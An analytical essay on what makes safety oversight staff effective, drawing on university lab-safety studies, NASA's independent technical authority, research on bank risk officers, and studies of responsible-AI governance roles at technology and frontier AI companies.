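Researchers at Eastern University cooperated more readily with safety staff who were often in their laboratories and did menial work there. The best evidence is Huising's comparison of the university's health physicists, who came every week or two, with its biosafety officers, who came about once a year. Nobody has shown that the more frequent visits prevented accidents.

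### Two ways of doing the same job

Huising shadowed both groups five days a week for four months, then returned several days a month for almost two years. Huising compared them across the 71 laboratories that both groups oversaw. The groups had nearly the same duties but differed in who did the routine work.

The biosafety officers hired a contractor to collect needles and broken glass, left the eyewash stations to the facilities department, and had the laboratories sterilise their own waste. They visited by appointment and dealt mostly with one designated person in each laboratory. The health physicists did all the work themselves. At least every two weeks they went over each laboratory with a Geiger counter and took wipe samples from the floors and sinks. They also delivered supplies and packed up the radioactive waste.

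Hospital staff call chores like these "scut work", meaning menial tasks that someone less qualified could do. Professions usually try to hand such work to others, because it is dirty and makes them look less expert. Huising traces the difference at Eastern to the preferences of the people who founded each group, the health physicists in 1949 and the biosafety officers in 1977. Each group began with a handful of laboratories and kept its habits as the number grew past a hundred. Other universities divide the work differently, so neither the law nor the materials required Eastern's arrangement.

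### From carrying waste to winning compliance

Collecting waste gave the health physicists a reason to walk into a laboratory unannounced and talk to the students and technicians as well as the professor. They learned how each laboratory worked. One of them, who had been at Eastern for 40 years, visited a group more often when he noticed tension. It could mean that people were close to a discovery or about to publish, and they made mistakes at those times. The health physicists also learned which researchers they had to threaten and which they only had to tease in front of colleagues.

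The biosafety officers tried to learn about laboratories by reading the major journals and each group's web page, and they hoped researchers would see them as peers. But when a new student asked where to put a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, one officer gave the wrong answer, even after several clarifying questions. Another officer found a six-pack of beer in a laboratory fridge during the holidays and went straight to the PI about a "serious issue", whereas a health physicist who found a coffee cup in the bin would have spoken to the people in the room.

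Eastern's chemists complained that the safety staff knew too little chemistry. The biosafety officers' experience suggests that teaching inspectors more science would not have been enough.

Because they were in the laboratory, the health physicists also saw what researchers needed, and they did favours that had little to do with radiation. They lent their own laboratory to a demanding professor during renovations and moved his refrigerators. He was grateful and told them things about the faculty that they found invaluable. The most senior health physicist climbed into a vent room to change filthy exhaust filters because a contractor would have taken several days to come.

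The biology department once held a meeting about moving several laboratories. In the first 70 minutes, the faculty learned that they would have to pay outside technicians to move their chemical and biological materials, because the biosafety officers would not do it and did not trust graduate students to. The health physicist then spoke for about five minutes, offering to survey, pack and move the radioactive material himself if the scientists stopped using it two days beforehand. A professor thanked him afterwards and became more welcoming when he came to inspect.

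Favours like these made researchers feel they owed the health physicists something, which helped when the health physicists wanted them to change their practices. One health physicist found a contaminated hypodermic needle loose in the rubbish. The researcher he approached said that they had been told to do this and that the training was confusing. He listened, admitted that she might be right, and arranged for the laboratory to be retrained within a week. He also left her a proper container and told her to get the needles out of the bag herself.

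Both groups of staff required researchers to keep laboratory doors closed. One researcher said this would mean getting up about 40 times a day. When the health physicists found a door open, they let people grumble, agreed that the rule was a nuisance and repeated it. One health physicist grinned and told a researcher, "I'm watching you", then looked in over the next two days to show he meant it.

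None of this made researchers admire the health physicists. One professor introduced a health physicist to his laboratory as "here to tell you about some bullshit". But relational authority does not depend on admiration, and people can willingly comply with someone they joke about. Winning that authority also meant giving up some professional dignity, since a health physicist with a doctorate in nuclear medicine might have to lie on his back under a bench to check a sink trap.

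### Where the complaints went

During the fieldwork, researchers raised seven complaints about the health physicists' practices and 13 about the biosafety officers'. The health physicists settled all seven in the laboratory. The biosafety officers settled two, and the other 11 reached managers. Three complaints were nearly the same for both groups:

| Complaint | About the health physicists | About the biosafety officers |
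|---|---|---|
| Licences take several weeks | Settled in the laboratory | Settled in the laboratory |
| It is unclear how to dispose of contaminated needles | Settled in the laboratory | Managers gave the task to the health physicists |
| Laboratory doors have to stay closed | Settled in the laboratory | The university changed the rule |

Managers made the biosafety officers write down procedures that the officers had previously explained case by case. Once the procedures were on paper, departments could oversee waste, licensing questions and laboratory moves without the officers. The health physicists kept control of their work and got extra staff and money for taking on the needles.

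The managers were not neutral judges, because they wanted to standardise the work of both groups and complaints gave them an opportunity to do so. Both groups had worked for decades without serious trouble before Eastern created its management system, and Huising points out that complaints would have mattered much less without a system for collecting them.

Huising's observations fit Gray and Silbey's suggestion that professors who rarely meet regulators tend to see them as obstacles. But two groups at one university are a small sample, and the difference between radioactive and biological materials may have mattered more than Huising allows. A health physicist can show a researcher contamination by holding a Geiger counter over the bench, while biosafety officers have no equally quick way to prove their point.

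Complaints are also a poor measure of safety. The biosafety officers admitted that no regulation required closed doors, and researchers argued that opening a door with chemicals in their hands could cause a spill. If the researchers were right, their complaint got rid of a bad rule, while the health physicists' good relations with researchers kept a similar one in place. Huising did not measure how often doors stayed shut, and reports that recorded accidents did not differ between the two approaches before the new system.

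### Relational regulation

The new departmental coordinators lacked the specialists' training, so they had to learn what to require from the people around them. Huising and Silbey call their approach "relational regulation", which means keeping laboratories close to the rules by working through the many people whose decisions affect compliance, while accepting that perfect compliance is impossible. They divide it into four practices, and the coordinators used all four to decide what researchers could pour down the sink. Sink disposal was also among the complaints about the biosafety officers, so the two articles probably describe the same dispute from different sides.

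The coordinators began by comparing their difficulties at weekly meetings, which Huising and Silbey call "narrating the gap". A specialist had told one coordinator that animal waste needed bleach but that bleach could not go down the drain. Another coordinator warned that this specialist knew biosafety but tended to forget the sewer regulations.

The coordinators then asked anyone who might know the answer, whatever their job ("inquiring without constraint"). One coordinator's spouse told them that a 10% bleach solution was strong enough to decontaminate blood. Scientists said that machinery in the basement purified whatever they poured away, and a coordinator with a friendly contact in the facilities department set out to learn where the pipes went.

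Fitting the conflicting stories together ("integrating pluralistic accounts") showed that the scientists' belief had once been partly true. One old building had treated its waste water, so specialists had allowed scientists there to pour more down the drain. Some buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid, but later renovations removed some and disconnected others. Scientists kept their habits when they moved and passed them on to their students.

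Finally, the coordinators settled on a rule that people could follow ("crafting pragmatic accommodations"). A sticker above the sinks listed 11 categories of substance that could go down the drain. Researchers had to bottle everything else for collection, although coordinators could make exceptions, for example where a hood had a purifying drain. The specialists objected that one list for every laboratory fell below the highest standard and created unnecessary waste. They were right about the waste, since some laboratories would now bottle liquids they could safely have poured away. But the specialists had helped create the confusion by giving tailored advice without explaining that it applied only to a particular building.

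The EPA returned in the seventh year of the consent decree and lifted it. The agency accepted that Eastern did not always follow every regulation, but was satisfied that the university could now find and deal with lapses. Its decision is better evidence than a lack of complaints, though it judged the whole management system, not the coordinators' conversations. Huising and Silbey think relational regulation works only when outside inspection is a threat and coordinators have unscheduled time and managers who leave them alone. Some coordinators never adopted this approach, and a few of those left within months.

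Personal attention can also help when a senior scientist ignores a requirement. The department head finally finished his online training with a coordinator beside him. Basbug and colleagues concede that staff could not do this if many scientists refused, but think it is practical for the few who do. More often, the staff they interviewed began by prodding and explaining, then threatened to involve someone more powerful. When a laboratory still did nothing, they sometimes fixed the problem themselves. The health physicists helped before there was a dispute, so researchers were less likely to learn that staff would do the work for them if they refused.

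### Students who inspect one another

Another approach is to have researchers check their colleagues. In 2012, Dow Chemical scientists working in university laboratories were surprised by the conditions there, according to Martin, Miller and Pinkhassik, in *Starting and Sustaining a Laboratory Safety Team (LST)*, and the company offered to help. At the University of Minnesota, each laboratory in chemistry and chemical engineering already had a student or postdoc as its safety officer, and seven of them volunteered to start a Joint Safety Team with mentors from Dow. An early clean-up week disposed of 321 samples of unidentified waste, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dow + U = lab safety*. This removed hazards, but its effect on attitudes is unclear.

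Other universities copied the idea. Martin and colleagues interviewed 16 active teams, almost all in chemistry departments. The teams put up posters, organise visits to one another's laboratories and collect reports of near misses. Most projects cost tens or hundreds of dollars. Most teams work with their EHS office, but a few avoid it because they see its staff as "the police".

Several teams said their near-miss reporting systems had disappointed them, even though students are at the bench every day and should hear about problems that an inspector would miss. Students talked about incidents in private but did not report them, often because they feared retaliation and thought the details would identify them even on an anonymous form. A fellow student may be easier to talk to than a safety officer, but cannot protect them if a PI retaliates.

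The teams also struggled to tell whether they were making laboratories safer. They usually judged an event by whether it took place and how many people came. Miller (2019), in *Impact of a pilot laboratory safety team*, surveyed participants before and after a workshop on starting such teams and found that they became more confident about teaching safety. This does not show that they or their colleagues worked more safely.

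Minnesota has the best data. *Semi-Quantitative Indicators of Safety Culture Evolution Through Graduate Researcher Led Initiatives* (Adrahtas, Bresnahan and colleagues, 2025) analyses ten years of peer inspections there, covering about 51 research groups in a typical semester. Twice a year, safety officers from three or four laboratories inspect one another's laboratories and rate about 13 items, such as protective equipment and chemical labels. A high rating now requires a written reason or a photograph, and about 12% of laboratories lost points when the team began enforcing this in autumn 2017.

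The share of items rated "Needs Attention" roughly halved between the first inspections, in autumn 2012, and the second, the following spring, and kept falling for the next two years. Adrahtas and colleagues see this as evidence that the inspections worked. They may be right, but the team changed its rating scale at the same time as the initial drop. The first inspectors could only mark an item as acceptable or not, while the second group could also call it exemplary. The team had no detailed criteria for each item until 2015, so inspectors were relying on their own judgement during most of the improvement. There was also no comparison with departments that had no team.

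After 2014, problems were almost always more common in autumn than in the following spring. The most likely reason is that laboratories fixed faults during the academic year and slipped back over the summer, when new people arrived and the team rested. If so, even a successful programme has to keep repeating its work.

During the pandemic, safety officers rated their own laboratories. When colleagues resumed inspections in autumn 2021, the number of low ratings doubled from the previous spring. Laboratories may have become more careless as they filled up again, but the officers had probably also rated their own laboratories too generously. An inspector who works nearby still needs to come from outside the group being inspected.

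### Can safety staff get too close?

Overseers who work every day beside the people they oversee, as evaluators embedded in AI companies do, may begin to protect them, which scholars of regulation call capture. Huising's account gives grounds for this worry. One health physicist said that if you fix a problem in the laboratory, "there is no record" and nobody outside knows about it. This preserves a good relationship, but it also stops the university from learning that its training on needles is confusing. Texas Tech missed a similar chance to learn when a PI dealt privately with a student's oversized batch of explosive. Health physicists could avoid part of this problem by recording what went wrong without naming the laboratory.

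Nothing suggests that the health physicists ignored serious hazards. They enforced an unpopular rule about doors, and the one who offered to move the biologists' laboratories insisted on two days without radioactive work. But Huising was studying their authority rather than checking their judgement, so might not have noticed a hazard they had come to accept.

The US Army has faced a similar problem with its mental health staff. The Society for Military Psychology's *Spotlight on Research* lists loss of objectivity and drift from professional standards among the possible disadvantages of placing psychologists inside military units. *Warriors versus experts* (DiBenigno, 2016), a 30-month study, compared how mental health staff and commanders dealt with each other in four brigades. Commanders wanted soldiers ready for a mission when clinicians wanted them to recover, and the two sides regularly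 found solutions that served both aims in only two of the brigades.

Yale Daily News reported that in the arrangement that worked, each clinician dealt with particular commanders but was based in a clinic with other clinicians. Clinicians without assigned commanders had no chance to build relationships with commanders. DiBenigno argues that regular contact let the two professions cooperate, while the home clinic kept clinicians from simply adopting the commanders' view. One-off training exercises did not have the same lasting effect, according to MIT Sloan's *Exit Strategy*.

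Eastern's health physicists had a similar arrangement, since they worked in the laboratories but belonged to a group of fellow specialists. So did the departmental coordinators, once the university paired each of them with a partner in the central office. Evidence from four brigades and one university is not enough to show that this arrangement prevents capture, but it is a sensible precaution.

### What frequent visits cost

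UCLA had about 20 inspectors for roughly 2,000 laboratories, or about 100 each. To match the health physicists' schedule of a visit every two weeks, each inspector would have had to make about 2,600 visits a year, or more than ten every working day, compared with 100 a year for annual inspections. A university that could not afford this might reserve frequent visits for laboratories with the most dangerous materials.

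Safety staff can also learn from the people who do the menial work. Waste contractors told Eastern's junior biosafety officer when a bin of needles appeared outside a laboratory that had never produced any. Through these reports he had found several laboratories that were using pathogens, and he could visit them to check that they knew the procedures. A senior colleague saw no need for this, because the rules already required laboratories to register.

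## Do independence, sanctions and the power to stop work make oversight staff effective?

Formal powers can make a researcher act on a finding, but there is little evidence that they reduce accidents. At one university, a letter threatening to close a laboratory always got a response. Banks with senior risk officers and active risk committees fared better in the 2008 financial crisis than other banks, but banks that created these roles only because a law required them became no safer.

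### Drafting the penalties at Eastern

Eastern's settlement with the EPA required it to state the possible consequences of departing from its safety procedures. The first version was a two-page set of guidelines that hardly anyone had debated. Huising and Silbey report that the final version ran to 12 pages and took hundreds of hours of negotiation between academic leaders, the university's attorney, the safety staff and the people who ran the laboratories. The three levels of severity barely changed, and the additions were mostly principles and qualifications, apart from a long list of who was responsible for what.

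The committee struggled to decide what should count as a violation. Members discussed the difference between a coffee cup in a laboratory's bin and a half-drunk one on the counter. A facilities coordinator recalled a motor that had melted and dripped hot plastic inches from packing material, which showed that clutter could be dangerous. A professor replied that some students simply lived more cluttered lives, and warned against becoming "hygiene police".

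The scientists worried most that a record-keeping system that automatically added up small lapses would eventually treat them as a serious offence and interrupt their research. The committee therefore agreed that nobody would record a minor lapse unless it came up in an official inspection. One member objected that a person could get five spoken warnings from five people and never have to fix anything, because nobody would know it was a repeat offence. About half the people in the room said they spent most of their time on chronic problems.

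The final rules set no "mandatory sentence" for any incident. Each department's safety committee would judge how serious an incident was, considering how much control the person had over it, and would build up its own "common law" over time. This discretion is sensible, since a student who once forgets a label doesn't need a disciplinary file, and a PI can't repair a fume hood that the facilities office has neglected for months. But the rules define a very serious incident partly by persistent repetition, which is hard to prove from conversations that nobody wrote down.

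It was also unclear who would confront an unwilling professor. The facilities coordinator described the chain of command as a series of people to whom the PI could say "don't bother me", ending with the "all powerful" departmental committee. Huising and Silbey took this description as ironic, because the professors on that committee did not want to be bothered either. The head of radiation protection could remember only three cases reaching the university-wide level in more than 25 years. In one, a scientist had intentionally broken rules and said so in an email, and the university's president recommended dismissal.

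The negotiations nearly collapsed when the attorney edited the finished draft. Most of her changes were grammatical, but committee members were so offended that they stopped taking part for a long while. They wanted complete minutes and recorded votes before they would continue. Although they had just agreed to keep minor lapses off the record, they evidently valued a record when someone else could change their decisions.

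### The third letter

Basbug and colleagues, who probably studied the same university, describe what happened when a laboratory failed several inspections in a row. The professor received a letter asking for a clean-up and saying that inspectors would return in a few weeks. The third such letter said that if problems remained, the university would have to close the laboratory to research until the professor corrected them. A postscript added that the university would then have to tell any federal funder that the work had stopped.

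The third letter always got a positive response. Yet the researchers found from the university's records that it had never closed a laboratory for safety violations. It had closed some for financial misconduct or scientific fraud, and had told the funding agencies immediately.

The absence of closures doesn't show whether the university would have carried out its threat, because a threat that always works never has to be carried out. The threat could work even if professors doubted it, because closure would be so much worse for them than complying. Suppose that fixing the problems would take a laboratory two days and a closure would stop its work for 60. A PI who cared only about lost time should comply if the chance of closure were more than two in 60, or about 3%. The closures for fraud may have persuaded professors that the chance was at least that high.

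But a professor who knows that only the third letter matters can ignore the first two without consequence, and the hazard remains in the meantime. Some professors apparently never received a third letter. One coordinator's most difficult laboratory had the same findings for several years before a departmental committee stepped in, which is hard to explain if three failures reliably led to a threat of closure. Perhaps its faults were too minor to fail an inspection, or perhaps nobody wanted to send the letter.

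Basbug and colleagues don't say how many third letters the university sent, so "always" could cover a few cases or many. They also don't say whether the laboratories stayed in order afterwards. The letters are good evidence that a threat can get a professor's attention, but weaker evidence that it changes how a laboratory works.

A threat works only if the PI knows that someone can carry it out. Before Sangji's death, even the managers of UCLA's safety office disagreed about whether it could close a laboratory, so a professor there had little reason to expect a closure.

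### Changing who the safety office reports to

Texas Tech responded to its 2010 explosion by moving the safety office from the facilities organisation to the vice president for research. This made it easier for an ignored finding to reach someone with influence over a PI's career.

Some of the people involved thought the problem went beyond reporting lines. In a 2021 discussion published by DCHAS, the American Chemical Society's division for chemical safety, a participant from Texas Tech said that before the accident "individual oversight often meant no oversight". Another participant thought a university had little leverage over professors unless it hired people who already cared about safety, rewarded them for it, or had colleagues who demanded it. Moving an office under a vice president for research does not create those rewards, though the vice president could help with them.

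The University of California relied more on frequent inspections and on the safety programme it had promised prosecutors. Its chemists published about as much under the stricter rules as before. This counters the objection that strict oversight reduces research output, but it does not show that fewer people were hurt.

Neither university seems to have published a comparison showing whether PIs corrected more findings, or had fewer injuries, because of the changes. Comparing the number of violations before and after would be misleading, since a university that inspects four times as often will probably find more faults even if its laboratories are safer. A better measure would be the share of serious findings corrected by the deadline, which UCLA's safety office could have calculated from its own reports.

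### NASA's independent engineers

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia wanted to separate technical judgement from pressure over money and schedules. In 2003 it recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's engineering standards. Only this authority could grant exceptions to them, and it would check independently that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule. The board also wanted headquarters to control the shuttle's safety staff, who had depended on the programme for their resources.

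NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who appointed engineers to exercise it for particular systems. It later passed the authority through engineering managers at its field centres, outside the chain of command that ran the shuttle programme. In 2005, an independent panel reviewing NASA's preparations to fly again accepted the agency's plan for the authority, although seven members wrote separately that weaknesses in leadership and management remained.

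A test came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the loss of Columbia. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching, because foam on parts of the fuel tank could still break off and hit the shuttle. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. Neither appealed, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

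Before the Challenger accident, the officials who made the final decision to launch never learned that engineers had objected. In 2006 the objections reached Griffin, who was in charge and had to reject them openly and give reasons. Independence had made him better informed, but it had not given the engineers a veto. One safe landing can't show whether he was right, since risky launches usually succeed too.

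### Rank and pay in banks

Banks offer better statistics than laboratories or space agencies because there are many banks, and they publish a lot about their managers and losses. A bank's chief risk officer monitors risks across the whole company, including those taken by traders who may bring in a lot of money. A safety coordinator dealing with a professor who has large grants faces a similar problem, although a chief risk officer is usually much more senior.

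Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index of the strength of each bank's risk management from six measures. Four concerned the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average.

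They combined the six measures with principal component analysis, which gives more weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together, so they didn't have to decide how important each one was. Banks had to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so the researchers assumed that any risk officer not among them earned slightly less than the fifth, though many probably earned far less.

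The main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares during the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, a smaller proportion of bad loans, and better profits and share returns. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, a typical difference between banks, was associated with about 11% lower tail risk.

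Ellul and Yerramilli also found this pattern when they compared each bank only with itself in other years, using data from 1995 to 2010, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain it. The average bank's shares lost 4.7% on their worst days. If its index rose by one standard deviation, the model predicts an average loss of about 4.1% on such days the following year.

A change in a bank's attitude to risk could still explain the result. After a scare, a bank may promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest investments at the same time, in which case the promotion might not have reduced its risk. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli needed something that strengthened a bank's risk management without otherwise affecting its risk. They used how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after Russia's financial crisis, and the results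 were similar.

This approach assumes that what similar-sized banks did around 1999 affected a bank's later losses only through its risk management. But banks of the same size may have had other things in common, such as the expectation that the government would rescue them. The link between other banks' changes and a bank's own index was also only moderately strong. The usual test of its strength gave 12.8 for the crisis years and 9.2 for the longer period, and economists often want at least ten. Ellul and Yerramilli say that both explanations probably matter and are very hard to separate.

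Their results also offer less support for promoting risk officers than the index suggests. When they separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's committee, the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with the committee's quality. The officer's pay was mainly linked to higher profits. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure on its own had a statistically significant link with tail risk. To reduce risk, a senior officer may need an informed board that listens.

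### Risk officers that the law required

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. This provided something closer to an experiment, because some banks already had both while others had to create them.

Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three other economists examined the effect in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024). They measured how much risk changed at banks that the law forced to act, then subtracted the change at large banks that already complied. Both groups faced the rest of the new law, so the effects of its other provisions should largely cancel out. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

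*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary of the study on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports no evidence that the new roles reduced risk. The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis, with different measures of risk. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14%, and showed no statistically significant change in the remaining 83%. The evidence is weaker for risk officers than for committees because too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold used to assess the officers' effect.

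Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, likewise found no reduction in risk at banks that set up a committee because the law required it. Banks that chose to have one did better, especially if its members knew a lot about risk, but while these banks had lower tail risk, their share prices were more volatile. The difference between voluntary and required committees suggests that part of the benefit Ellul and Yerramilli found came from the kind of bank that wants strong oversight.

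The studies can still be reconciled. Dodd-Frank required a bank to have a risk officer but couldn't make the chief executive listen to one, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli measured the officer's standing as well as whether the bank had one. They also found that strong risk management was associated with better results mainly in the crisis. The years after 2010 in the newer studies included no comparable crisis, so those studies may have missed the benefit.

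*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) is more pessimistic. It asks why banks that appointed chief risk officers then bought many more complex, untested derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked at the time, says the study covered the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. It argues that risk officers came to the job wanting to earn the highest return for a given amount of risk, and favoured derivatives as a way to do it.

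In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell described risk officers who wanted to reduce the financial cushions their banks kept against losses, because they thought the cushions did not serve shareholders. Other managers may also have become less careful about risk once somebody else was officially in charge of it. Psychologists call this moral licensing: doing something responsible makes people feel freer to be irresponsible later.

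A bank planning to buy more derivatives might also hire a risk officer to manage them, so it is difficult to know which decision came first. Holding more derivatives also doesn't necessarily mean losing more money. But the study identifies a problem that higher rank cannot solve, because promoting a risk officer who wants to take the bank to the edge of its limits only makes that easier.

### Good systems on paper

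Compliance work can also use up time that oversight staff need to find hazards. Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of risk committees at 14 banks, who said regulatory matters took up about half their meetings. Much of that time was spent preparing for the next official inspection or dealing with the last one. The chairs described themselves as active monitors, but several said the required work was a heavy burden.

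Eastern's safety staff also learned to prepare for auditors. Before the official audit of the new management system, they held a practice audit and deliberately chose "bad actors" for the interviews. According to Huising and Silbey, the staff wanted to see how badly these people would do and to make the official auditors less likely to interview them. The head of radiation protection hoped for a good result, but not one so good that the university would stop trying to change. He thought some colleagues also hoped the result wouldn't be too good, because a poor one might bring them more resources.

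The auditors approved the system's design. They treated many professors' poor knowledge of it as a lesser problem because the system could identify who needed more training, which is reasonable if someone then trains them. The approval shows that Eastern's system was well designed, but it is weaker evidence of what an ordinary professor knew, because staff chose the interviewees.

### Does formal power replace close contact?

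Eastern's experience suggests that formal power does not replace close contact. The management system was meant to correct itself by feeding inspection results back to the scientists. Huising and Silbey found that this feedback failed, and that laboratories became safer because coordinators, safety staff and student representatives surrounded the least cooperative professors and kept dealing with their laboratories' problems. Radiation staff, for instance, did not take a minor fault to the PI unless it happened regularly, so someone had to know the laboratory well enough to recognise when it did.

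The bank interviews support the same conclusion. One committee chair said the risk officer reported surprises earlier as their relationship improved. Every chair who discussed these contacts dealt mainly with the risk officer, often by phone between meetings, and none described a chief executive trying to stop them. The formal right to question the officer would have been much less useful if the officer had only answered the committee's questions.

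Oversight staff seem to need some power as well as contact with scientists. Eastern's first chemistry coordinator worked inside the department but soon left, unhappy with the lack of authority. The health physicists were much more successful. They did scientists favours and joked with them, but they also controlled access to radioactive materials through a licensing system.

No study has separated the two influences, but a large university could do so by randomly assigning some laboratories to fortnightly visits and leaving the rest with two inspections a year. Within each group, it could send half of the laboratories a closure warning after the first failed inspection and the other half only after the third. If the early warning worked just as well in laboratories that staff rarely visited, the university could make far fewer visits.

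## Do AI engineers and researchers discount governance staff in the same way?

Engineers at technology companies often ignore the templates that governance staff give them, or fill them in after they finish the work. Deadlines seem to explain much of this, and the evidence that rank matters is weaker. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, may be different, but hardly anyone has studied how researchers there treat oversight staff.

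### Who can stop a model

University safety officers rarely have the power to halt an experiment. At frontier AI developers, a few overseers can help stop a model's release, but they are senior, and at least one has been a prominent scientist.

Under the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, company experts write a report on the risks of its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The procedure has no rule for what happens if they disagree. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Both must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to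 the risk from competitors' models.

In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan was a physicist, a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer, so a researcher might disagree with him but could hardly dismiss him as an administrator who didn't understand the work.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company, recommends safeguards for its most capable models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leadership can reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for ending leadership's power to override the group. Lawyers and compliance staff have a larger role in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European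 law.

The companies' documents give oversight roles these powers:

| Role | Kind of staff | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | Technical in 2024 | Decides with the chief executive |
| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | Leaders from several functions | Recommends safeguards, which leadership can reject |
| Legal department (OpenAI) | Non-technical | Decides which updates the governance framework needs; no stated veto over a release |
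| Chief compliance officer and general counsel (OpenAI) | Non-technical | Can propose changes to the governance framework; no stated veto over a release |
| Outside procedural reviewers (Anthropic) | Not specified | Check whether the company followed its procedures; no stated veto |

On paper, non-technical staff at OpenAI mostly look after the rules, and other people make the decisions about the models. Policy staff are not among those who can propose changes to the company's governance framework. Staff can still have influence without a veto, since a general counsel who warned that a launch would break the law would presumably be hard to ignore.

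Both companies also promise something like an internal audit. OpenAI commits to continuing legal and compliance reviews and to assessing its governance framework at least once a year. Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews and an outside review about once a year. The outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe.

OpenAI's arrangements are changing quickly. In August 2026 it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The governance framework of May still lists a head of preparedness. The same month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its original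 preparedness rules obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it.

Most companies that build AI products are not frontier developers, and their responsible AI staff have varied jobs. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes four such people who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. One managed the rules for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Another was a compliance lead who tested systems for safety before release and tracked the findings through tickets and quarterly reports. A third classified reported failures by severity. A study that counts everyone with "compliance" in their job title as non-technical will therefore misclassify some of them.

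### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them reported that companies gave responsible AI (RAI) work a lower priority than other AI development. RAI staff often had to work within schedules and budgets that product teams had set, which sometimes left time for only a superficial check for bias. Managers assigned engineers to the main models first. Leaders often resisted RAI work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

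All of this can happen without an engineer looking down on anyone. An engineer with no free hours before a launch may skip a fairness test no matter who asked for it. The executives who set the launch date have in effect decided how much the test matters, but the RAI employee may experience their decision as the engineer's lack of interest.

Some companies have created review boards for algorithms, modeled partly on the boards that review research on human subjects. Deng and colleagues found that such boards were rare and often lacked clear authority, enough resources or a place in the development process. Human-subjects boards can stop a study, so the comparison often overstates the power of algorithm review boards.

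Engineers sometimes have a good reason to set governance advice aside. More than 100 of the studies found RAI tools and guidelines too general to apply to real systems. Compliance staff and product managers said they felt unprepared to turn broad principles into instructions that a development team could follow. Engineers often lacked training in explaining test results to colleagues in compliance. When a lawyer tells an engineer to make a model "fair", the engineer has much the same complaint as the chemist who wanted to know how tightly to cap a jar of acid.

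Other findings suggest that compliance staff have some influence. Practitioners often won support for RAI work by pointing to laws, especially at companies with established legal and compliance departments. This would be a poor tactic if engineers and executives routinely dismissed legal staff. However, the possible fine may persuade them more than the person who mentions it.

Conditions for governance staff have improved since the first studies. In a 2019 study by Metcalf and others, companies sometimes told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. In early studies, including one by Rakova and others in 2021, some practitioners believed their work raised no responsible AI (RAI) issues. Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2023 onwards more often described dedicated RAI jobs, mandatory checklists and internal audits. Some employees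 had documentation among their performance targets. The older studies are useful as history, but many of the people they describe were volunteers doing work that companies now assign and pay for.

The large number of studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because studies that ask similar people similar questions can share the same blind spots. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies reported watching people at work while asking them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers mostly spoke to machine-learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers, and about 80% of the studies included participants from the United States. All nine reviewers, five of them at Microsoft Research, had published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

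The literature shows convincingly that RAI work gets too little time and money. It cannot show how much the standing of RAI staff contributes to the shortage, because the review describes no experiment in which engineers received the same request from a compliance officer and from a senior engineer.

### Twenty-two hours at one company

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) carried out one of the few studies to observe governance staff and data scientists together, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. They worked with a technology organisation that wanted to introduce responsible AI (RAI) processes throughout its business and had asked them and other outsiders for help. Between April and November 2023 they attended three meetings of the governance team, eight meetings of project teams and four one-to-one working sessions between a governance employee and a data scientist. They also interviewed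 two governance employees and three data scientists, and spoke informally with two developers. They spent about 22 hours observing and wrote more than 50 pages of notes.

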